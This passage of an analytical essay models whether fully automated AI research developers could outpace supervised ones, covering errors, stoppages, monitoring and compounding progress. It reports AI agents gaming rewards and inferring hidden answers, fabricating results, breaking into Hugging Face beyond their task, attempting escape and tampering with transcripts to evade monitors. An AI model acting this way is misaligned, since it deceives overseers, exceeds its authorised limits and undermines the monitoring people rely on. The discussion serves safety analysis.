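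This trend could speed up if developers train for the skill directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) builds a training set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from published leaderboards, each labelled with the idea that did better. Labelling the pairs doesn't require human ratings, and a large developer could use its many unpublished results, including failures, in the same way. Anthropic suggests that taste might be just another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. The results on experiment design support this view, but nobody has shown comparable progress at choosing which problems to work on.

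### Easy gains for agents and hard ones for people

If AI takes over some kinds of research before others, people's value depends on how much is left beyond its reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and can reach everything. If agents can reach a share λ of the apples, then:

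share left on the tree = λ*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of money. The first term is what remains on the lower branches, where both people and agents pick, and the second is what remains on the higher branches.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. Spending $1 million on people alone would find 63% of all the improvements. The shares found are then:

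| Budget | Agents alone | People alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 52% | 18% | 52% |
| $1 million | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| $3 million | 60% | 95% | 97% |

The best split is to spend the first $260,000 on agents and everything after that on people. Agents do better than people on a small budget, but a second team of agents achieves almost nothing once the first has made the easy gains.

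The model includes money but not time, so it leaves out the automated developer's main advantage, speed. Cunningham and Shetty note that a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents. This favours supervised developers, but the model leaves it out too.

One place to look for this pattern is the *NanoGPT speedrun*, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. One of the most important human contributions was Muon, a new method for updating a model during training. It reduced the time by 21% and has since been used to train much larger models. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved around 1% each, for example by replacing slow code with faster library functions.

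METR used the contest to compare the costs of human and AI research. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI system estimate the work behind each record. From these, it estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or about $2,500 in labour, for each further 1% improvement. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human labour should have achieved about 4%.

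METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, far less than the roughly $250,000 worth of human work that had gone into the contest.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much people need to spend for each 1% gain. If they need $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400, and if they need only $1,000, it falls to $120. METR also left out people's computing costs, but counted the agents' experiments, which made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. The levelling-off in the agents' results is better evidence for the apple-picking model, since METR thinks cheaper experiments would be unlikely to raise their best result. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's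 gain came from changes worth keeping, and described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings.

METR ran its agents without human help, so it didn't measure how well people and agents work together. It suggests that people who use AI wisely should outperform both people and agents working alone, but warns that some earlier teams of people and AI did worse than people without AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test also excluded the newest models of the time, including Opus 5. The exclusion matters because Opus 4.8 was still slightly below the expert baseline on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, with a multiplier of 0.84. A repeat with Opus 5.5 might give a very different horizon.

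Cunningham and Shetty extend their model to ask whether AI agents could keep raising their own reach by picking apples that improve the next generation of agents. Let *f* be the density of apples just above the agents' current reach, and β the extra reach that each apple provides. Agents can keep improving without people only if *f*β is greater than 1. If it is 0.75, an initial gain of one point in reach leads to gains of 0.75, 0.56 and so on, and the total never exceeds four points. An automated developer would then stall, while a supervised one could continue with ideas from people. If *f*β stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the agents eventually reach everything that people can.

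## Errors, cheating and stoppages in lightly supervised research

Even agents that could find every improvement people can would still make mistakes, and a developer without supervisors has to catch them some other way. Mistakes slow the developer down in three ways. The developer has to throw away work that rests on a bad result. An unnoticed fault can end up in the next model, which then does the next round of research. And after a serious incident, the developer may have to stop.

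### Wasted work

An error wastes more work the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a pipeline completes 20 sound cycles on average between errors, and each cycle builds on the one before. A developer that notices each error one cycle later discards two cycles, the faulty one and the one built on it, so 20 out of every 22 are useful (91%). A developer that notices ten cycles later discards 11, so only 20 out of every 31 are useful (65%). The second developer would need to run cycles 1.4 times as fast to keep up with the first, even though its agents are no more error-prone.

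Liu and colleagues measured invented results, one kind of error, in their AutoResearchClaw experiments. Their system rejects a paper if a number in its abstract or results doesn't match the register of logged measurements. The agent that writes the paper can read the register but can't change it.

When the researchers removed this check, the number of accepted papers rose from three out of ten to five. They then audited the papers by hand and found that three of the five contained numbers that appeared nowhere in the records. That left two genuine acceptable papers, compared with three when the check was in place. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but three out of five is a lot of papers with fabricated numbers, especially since each version had three attempts at every topic and the researchers kept only the best. A developer that counted only acceptances would have concluded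 that removing the check improved its system.

The check doesn't catch empty results. In the run on cross-validation, the eight zeros passed because they were real measurements. A person would probably have noticed eight identical zeros. A program could look for them too, but someone would have to think of that rule first. The system had looked for methods with identical code before running anything, but that didn't prevent the identical results.

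### Cheating on the score

Reward hacking is harder to catch than an empty result because it looks like success. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found the agents taking several shortcuts:

- On mathematics, they used the fact that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- On coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which models tended to be right.
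- They also wrote and ran their own tests of the coding solutions, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.
- They inferred some of the hidden answers from changes in their score.
- They trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

An agent can take the last shortcut without intending to deceive, and human researchers sometimes take it too. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of two points, the best of 20 runs will on average score 3.7 points above the method's true mean. An agent can easily do 20 runs, so it can report a steady series of improvements even if its methods are not improving.

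Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make their tests resistant to cheating, but they predicted none of these shortcuts. When they patched the tests, the agents found new ones. Limiting how often agents could submit answers worked only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. In mathematics and coding, a separate set of harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts, because they worked on those questions too. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

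The researchers' experience also suggests that human checking can be quick. They needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. They expect this to change if developers train agents only to get good results, since the agents may then find methods that work but nobody can understand.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure how capable agents are. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. For example, suppose a model honestly completes 45% of eight-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 65% if cheating counts as success, 56% if those attempts are left out, and 45% if cheating counts as failure.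 Its time horizon is therefore above eight hours under the first two rules and below eight hours under the third. A developer that counted cheating as success when deciding whether its agents could work alone would remove people too early.

### Errors that reach the next model

A fault in a finished model can waste the whole training run, while a faulty experiment may waste only a few cycles. For a 90-day run, a two-day human review beforehand saves time overall if it prevents more than one ruined run in 45.

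The developer may also fail to notice the fault and use the model for further research. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, whose aims differ from what people intended, could "poison" the development of their successors. The same thing could happen by accident. If a flawed test rewards cheating during training, the resulting model may cheat more often and then help write the tests for its successor. The weak-to-strong agents did something similar on a small scale. In the most extreme case, they repeatedly picked the luckiest of many trained models and used it to train the next generation.

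Whether inherited errors fade or build up depends on how many of them each generation passes on. Let *e* be the share of a model's research decisions that are wrong because of faults in how it was built. If each round of development adds new errors ε and passes on a fraction ρ of the old ones:

next model's error share = ε + ρ*e*

With ε at 2%, the error share levels off at 4% if ρ is 0.5 and at 20% if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is 1.1, meaning each faulty decision causes more than one in the next generation, the share passes 30% by the tenth model and keeps rising. An automated developer would also reach its tenth model sooner than a supervised one. Checks that don't depend on the previous model, such as human review, keep ρ low. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a frontier developer, so the size of this risk is unknown.

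AutoResearchClaw passes errors on in a milder way. It saves lessons from failed runs and adds them to the instructions for later ones, halving each lesson's weight every 30 days. Removing the lessons lowered the mean score from 5.62 to 5.14, but wrong lessons last as long as right ones. In a pipeline with five-hour cycles, a wrong lesson would influence 144 cycles before losing half its weight.

### The arithmetic of stopping

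If a pipeline runs for *T* months between stoppages and each stoppage lasts *d* months, then:

net speed = speed while running × *T*/(*T* + *d*)

A developer that stops for one month after every three months of running keeps three quarters of its speed. That would turn the 1.28-fold advantage from the example with slow experiments into 0.96, slightly worse than a supervised rival that never stops. In general, an advantage of *a* disappears when *d* reaches (*a* − 1)*T*:

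| Speed advantage while running | Stoppage per three months of running that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 1.08 | 7 days |
| 1.28 | 26 days |
| 2 | 3 months |
| 2.9 | 5.7 months |

If removing its last supervisors speeds up a developer's research only slightly, losing one week per quarter to errors, cheating or stoppages could cancel the gain. A developer that nearly triples its speed could have long interruptions and still make more progress than it would have with supervisors.

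Automated and supervised developers both waste some work and stop at times. The relative speed *m* is the automated developer's speed advantage while running, multiplied by its useful share of work and its share of time running, then divided by the same two shares for the supervised developer. Suppose the automated developer's work is 65% useful and it runs 75% of the time, while the supervised developer's work is 91% useful and it runs 90% of the time. An advantage of 2.9 then shrinks to 1.7, and an advantage of 1.28 shrinks to 0.76.

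### The stoppages of 2026

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, also during testing. These and later events led to several stoppages, and Anthropic chose another as a precaution:

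| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November to January | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

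OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. The company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. Some work remained on hold after the two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this included a significant number of research jobs involving cybersecurity or Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model.

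The September pause followed an escape attempt by a research model. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed using those models inside the company at the same time, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

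OpenAI's researchers could go on thinking, reading and coding while the frontier models were unavailable, perhaps with help from older models. A fully automated developer would have had to stop or switch to weaker agents, so the same 11 days would have delayed its research more.

The two pauses took up 25 of the 92 days in the July to September quarter. If all research had stopped on those days, OpenAI would have kept 73% of its normal speed. If only half the research had stopped, it would have kept 86%. An advantage of 1.28 over a rival that never paused would fall to 0.93 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. This was an unusually bad quarter, so the figures show how much a run of incidents can slow research and probably overstate the long-run average slowdown.

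OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Shelving a release reduces a company's revenue and delays it in overtaking competitors in the market, but doesn't necessarily slow its internal research. Anthropic similarly held back its model Mythos from February to June. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

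No incident prompted Anthropic's latest delay. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks, though, because research continues while the training run waits. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate used earlier, starting six weeks later would make the run about 14% more efficient. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety and security during the delay, so it will gain less than that.

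Outsiders can't check the length of this delay because, as the techtrenches.dev article points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The article still argues that the company moved something, because a filing from before its stock-market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

Anthropic has also started waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This loses much less than 14 days of progress because the previous model keeps working, but the loss grows as AI contributes more to its own improvement. If a new model arrives every 90 days, the wait reduces progress by 2.6% when each model makes research 20% faster, and by 8% when each model doubles the speed of research.

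People supervised the research at all of these developers, so the incidents can't show how a fully automated developer would fare. They suggest that there was too little supervision for the number of agents and their capabilities. With even less supervision, serious incidents would probably happen more often, which shortens *T*. Repairs might also take longer, because people who no longer follow the research would first have to work out what had happened. However, people chose to make every one of these pauses. A developer willing to ignore its incidents would avoid the stoppages, at least until the damage forced it to act, but it would carry the errors into its later research.

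### Whether automated checks could replace people

Supporters of full automation can answer that people catch mistakes slowly, and that AI systems could check everything at once. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. In a pipeline with five-hour cycles, that would stop an error before the next cycle began. A person who returned on Monday might find 13 cycles built on an error from Friday evening.

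The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. If computing power limits the pace of research, the pipeline slows to 83% of its former speed, the equivalent of stopping for 18 days after every three months of running. The monitoring is worthwhile if it prevents more than that much stoppage or wasted work.

AI systems are useful for finding some kinds of fault. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training within 11 days. We don't know how long human security experts would have taken, but they would have struggled to try as many approaches in that time.

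Earlier in 2026, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, according to The Straits Times, but the two organizations haven't verified this. Chan and colleagues note that agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which a monitor would rely on. They regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

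Adding automated checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. Checkers built from the same model as the research agents seem likely to overlook many of the same faults as the agents, while people probably overlook different ones.

Automated checks make human review unnecessary only if adding a person would catch very little more. Being faster than people isn't enough, because a supervised developer can run all the same checks.

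A developer could test this by planting known faults in its own research, such as an invented number, a comparison that can't distinguish the methods, or a score that an agent can game. It would assign each fault at random to automated checks, human reviewers or both, then record how many faults each group missed, how long it took to find the others, and how much work false alarms interrupted. An outside team should design many of the faults, because the weak-to-strong researchers predicted none of the shortcuts their agents took. If the automated checks caught 300 such faults without missing one, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of faults of that kind.

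The results would also show when human review is worth the wait. If people catch one extra fault per 100 sound cycles, and each fault would have wasted 11 cycles, they save about 10% of the work. That doesn't justify having someone on call to approve every cycle, which lost 16% of the cycles in the four-week example. At two extra faults per 100 sound cycles, they save 18%, and the supervised pipeline gets slightly more useful work done.

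## How a speed advantage turns into an overtaking

A faster developer may need ten days or several years to close its rival's lead, depending on how much faster it is and whether its progress speeds up later research.

### Overtaking at a steady pace

Suppose the supervised developer leads by *L* months, counted in months of progress at its own pace. Over the next *t* months it makes *t* months of progress, and the automated developer makes *mt*. They are level when *mt* = *L* + *t*, which gives:

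overtaking time = *L*/(*m* − 1)

If the supervised developer is the one behind, and *m* is below 1, it needs *L*/(1 − *m*) months. For a three-month lead, using several values of *m* from the earlier examples:

| Relative speed *m* | Who catches up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Automated developer | 10 days |
| 2 | Automated developer | 3 months |
| 1.7 | Automated developer | 4 months |
| 1.28 | Automated developer | 11 months |
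| 1.08 | Automated developer | 38 months |
| 0.96 | Supervised developer | 75 months |
| 0.76 | Supervised developer | 12.5 months |
| 0.5 | Supervised developer | 6 months |

When *m* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the predicted overtaking time. If *m* is 1.28 give or take 0.13, overtaking could take anywhere from 7 to 20 months. An unexpected stoppage also causes a longer delay when *m* is close to 1. Losing one month adds more than four and a half months to the overtaking time when *m* is 1.28, but only about one month when *m* is 10.

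### When better AI speeds up research

The third premise in the case for automation is that the saved time compounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the feedback from better AI to faster research could overcome diminishing returns once AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues put numbers on it with an equation from the economics of innovation:

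d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) · *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of the developer's software, for example how capable a model it can train on a fixed amount of compute. d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is effective research labour, including the work that AI systems do.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed by 2^λ.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *A* doubles and labour stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls by a factor of 2^β.

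Under full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. (If *A* measures training efficiency, better software produces smarter researchers instead of more of them, and Chan and colleagues admit that *E* may not grow in proportion to *A*.) When *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1, continues at the same rate if *r* = 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

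The values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates, averaged over three subfields of AI research, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each time *A* doubles, the extra labour multiplies the pace of research by 2.64 and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2.01, so research becomes 1.31 times as fast and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from an estimated current doubling time for software of 4.5 months and find that the pace reaches ten times today's after about 17 months.

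Now put this developer three months behind a supervised rival that keeps doubling its own software quality every 4.5 months. The automated developer gets no head start in speed, since its first doubling also takes 4.5 months:

| Doublings completed | Months since automation | Position against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 months behind |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.9 months behind |
| 3 | 10.5 | Level |
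| 4 | 12.5 | 2.5 months ahead |
| 6 | 15.1 | 8.9 months ahead |
| 9 | 17.2 | 20 months ahead |

The three-month lead lasts between ten and eleven months. The automated developer would seem unremarkable for most of that time. A rival that responded only after falling behind would have very little time left. It would be 2.5 months behind two months after being overtaken, and 20 months behind less than five months later.

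Feedback has less effect on when the automated developer overtakes its rival if the developer starts out much faster. If its first doubling takes half as long as the rival's, it catches up in just under three months, about the same as with a steady *m* of 2. Feedback then mainly determines how far ahead it gets afterwards.

### What the ten-month estimate assumes

The λ value of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the economic model behind the equation keeps λ at or below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The estimate may be high partly because AI companies added researchers and compute together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers depended on having more compute. Chan and colleagues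 warn that this would make *r* too high for a developer whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months instead of 17, and the three-month lead lasts about 12 months. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but *r* alone doesn't determine how quickly.

The calculation also starts at today's pace, although full automation would suddenly add a huge amount of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to a working day, which implies a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. Chan and colleagues say the equation may not hold for such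 large amounts of labour. Taken literally, it gives the implausible result that a thousandfold increase in labour would make research almost 16,000 times as fast. The starting speed therefore has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the limits on experiments discussed earlier.

Another simplification favours the automated developer: the rival in the table never gets faster, even though AI does much of its research too. Suppose better models speed up both developers' research equally. A three-month lead is two thirds of a doubling, so the supervised rival's better models make its research about 1.2 times as fast. The automated developer has to gain more than that from removing people to start closing the gap. If its advantage at equal model quality is 1.28-fold, it catches up in about a year, but if the advantage is only 1.08-fold, it falls further behind.

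Compounding therefore helps whoever is ahead, unless the automated developer's feedback is stronger. It is probably somewhat stronger, because better models don't shorten the time a supervised developer spends waiting for people. The race would then fall between these two cases, but the supervised developer's lead would still be harder to close than the table suggests.

Revenue can produce a similar loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring an AI company more money for chips and data, which it can use to build still better models. Supervised and automated developers can both do this, and the money goes to whichever has the better product on sale.

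### If returns are below 1

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1. They measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This measure is inaccurate if important contributions came from a neighbouring field that grew at a different rate.

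An automatically generated summary of their article on the Effective Altruism Forum describes another estimate, based on figures from AI companies. If compute contributes about two thirds of research effort, the returns to labour alone fall by a factor of about three, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu raise the same concern by asking whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting those could raise *r*.

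If λ is only 0.73 and β is still 1.01, *r* falls to 0.72 and each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before. If the automated developer starts three months behind its rival and at the same pace, it never catches up. After three doublings, which take almost 17 months, it is six months behind.

The automated developer can still overtake its rival if removing people makes it much faster at the start. If its first doubling takes half as long as the rival's, it draws level after about three months. About a year after automation, its lead peaks at just under three months, then shrinks as its research slows. The rival regains the lead after roughly two years.

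That reversal requires the rival to keep up its pace, which would be difficult. When *r* is 1.39, a developer that doubles its software quality every 4.5 months must nearly quadruple its effective research labour each year. When *r* is 0.72, it needs about 13 times as much each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year, so AI would have to supply the rest. The rival would probably slow down as well, and the automated developer might keep its lead.

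Even with a high *r*, the acceleration has to end. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching effective limits, which it equates to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the tenfold pace arrives after an efficiency gain of only about 400-fold. If Forethought's assumption is roughly right, the automated developer could pull years ahead before reaching those limits, though its rival could eventually reach them too.

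### The time between rounds of research

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, a developer has to build the ideas into a new model before they improve the AI researchers. Ord calls the time for one cycle of research and model-building the *generation time*, and he argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

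In the continuous equation, any *r* above 1 makes *A* reach infinity on a particular date. With the values above, that takes about 19 months. Nobody expects infinite capability, but the equation implies extremely fast progress just before that date. Ord shows that *A* can't reach infinity on a fixed date if generation time has a minimum, because only a finite number of rounds then fit into any period and each adds a finite improvement. Progress can still be faster than exponential.

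Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and therefore complete the next generation in half the time. If the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, the total never exceeds four years. But if the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity, however much each generation achieves.

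Generation time has much less effect on when an overtaking happens than on what follows. Let the automated developer start three months behind at exactly its rival's pace, and suppose that its research speeds up only when a new model arrives, by the same 1.31 times for each doubling:

| Time between new models | Overtaking | Lead after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | After 8.8 months | 44 months |
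| 3 months | After 10 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | After 12.3 months | 8 months |

A developer that builds a new model twice a year overtakes only three and a half months later than one that builds a new model every month. By month 18, however, the developer with monthly models has a lead more than five times as large. With monthly models, overtaking takes less than the 10.5 months found earlier because research here starts speeding up before the first doubling is complete.

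Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but he expects such small changes to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. He finds it plausible that generations eventually reach a minimum length and that each one improves the AI by a fixed percentage. Progress would then go through four phases: today's exponential growth, a period of acceleration as machines replace people, much faster exponential growth at a steady rate, and finally a plateau.

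In the steady phase, human approvals would take up a larger share of each round, as they do whenever the rest of the work gets faster. If a round took ten days without people and human approvals added four days, an automated developer would complete 1.4 rounds for each one by its supervised rival, however good their models became.

The supervised developer would also have sped up a great deal, but that wouldn't protect a lead it built earlier. Suppose both developers once needed 70 days per round, and the supervised one led by 90 days. The supervised developer now needs 14 days per round, including four for human decisions, and works five times as fast as before. The automated developer skips those four days, so it needs 10 days and works seven times as fast. It gains two days of progress at the old pace every day and catches up after 45 days. If it had cut the same four days from a 70-day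 round, it would have been only 6% faster and would have needed more than four years to catch up.

Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would help show whether keeping people in the loop still slows development only slightly. He also warns that progress doesn't need to keep accelerating to be dangerous. A developer that became ten times faster and stayed at that speed would make as much progress each year as it used to make in a decade.

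### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues study *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems alone are enough to speed up progress, with no growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

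1. The growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
2. The increase in research effort from one extra ECI point.
3. The ECI points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at about 6.5.

To pass the threshold, one extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass it if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

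To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. They assume the older model gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. At that rate, each point of capability leads to a little over half a point more, so the extra gains fade. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold total gain.

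The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from employees' own estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would average only about 4% per point. People's work is also just one part of research effort. But the recent rate could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

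The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that covers only pretraining. Their list of existing evidence also includes a much higher one, covering all parts of model development, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Chan and colleagues' 4.5-month doubling time falls in between. With the other assumptions unchanged:

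| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed from each ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6.3-fold (doubling every 4.5 months) | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The estimated gain of 9% is well below the threshold in the first row, about equal to it in the second and above it in the third, so the conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends heavily on the lowest of the three growth rates. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, because OpenAI's use of its own coding models has increased sharply, which would raise the threshold again. In METR's research note, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

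Epoch AI agrees that low estimates of software progress have made an explosion look less likely than it should, but it also points to an error that makes one look more likely. Much of the measured progress may come from a few methods that work well only with large amounts of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, doubling algorithmic quality adds no capability until the developer gets more chips. If the real world is even partly like this, an automated developer short of chips would stall while a supervised rival that kept buying them continued to improve.

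### Temporary and narrow accelerations

A temporary acceleration can change who leads. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI is more useful for some tasks than others. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55% of what it was, and even making it free would only halve the total.

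Halving the cost doubles efficiency, which equals 4.5 months of progress at the pace used above. If only the automated developer made this gain, it could go from three months behind its rival to a month and a half ahead, and then return to its rival's pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect a similar pattern from their apple-picking model, with a burst of easy gains after each new generation of agents. If both developers use the same agents, though, both get the burst, and the automated developer benefits only from getting it sooner.

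Progress could also accelerate only in work whose results programs can check. The automated developer could then overtake the supervised one in coding and mathematics without having the better model for most customers. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But an AI system searching only for better benchmark scores might also discover a method that helps with every kind of task.

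### How to recognize an acceleration

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. This estimate is newer than Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, and it is the strongest sign so far that AI is speeding up AI research. A doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that the acceleration will continue by itself, because Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, and better tools can raise the pace once without raising it again.

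Theिspeed of the improvement matters. If AI doubled research effort over 16 ECI points, each point added about 4%, but if the doubling took only five points, each added about 15%, which is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened because so much of METR's evidence is unpublished.

A single impressive model is weaker evidence. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence after Anthropic released Mythos and concluded that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Mythos might have marked an acceleration, especially on tasks that agents carry out, but an unusually large increase in training compute could also explain its performance, and Anthropic might not be able to repeat that increase.

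The choice of measure can create or hide an acceleration. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement looks roughly steady in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Measuring a lead in months avoids this problem, since the supervised developer reaches a given level on the same date whichever scale is used. Forecasts of a future lead still have the problem, because they depend on how much each improvement speeds up the next.

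Ord adds that a short period of growth can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the third, progress would clearly be accelerating. But that pattern could continue for years without the measure suddenly becoming infinite, as it does in the simplest equation, or it could end the following month.

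A developer could measure the strength of the feedback more directly by randomly giving some of its researchers an older model. Suppose researchers' output typically varied by 50% around the average. If the two models were one ECI point apart, the experiment would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, which would take more than a thousand people per group. With models five points apart, the same rates would produce gains of 54% and 101%, and a few dozen people per group might be enough. The developer would have to give everyone equal compute for experiments and judge the value of the results instead of counting lines of code.

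## How long a lead lasts between developers

The race calculations so far leave out copying. A supervised developer that falls behind can still learn from the automated developer, and if it learns fast enough, the lead stops growing. The fourth premise in the case for automation is that rivals can't copy the leader quickly.

### How often the lead changes hands

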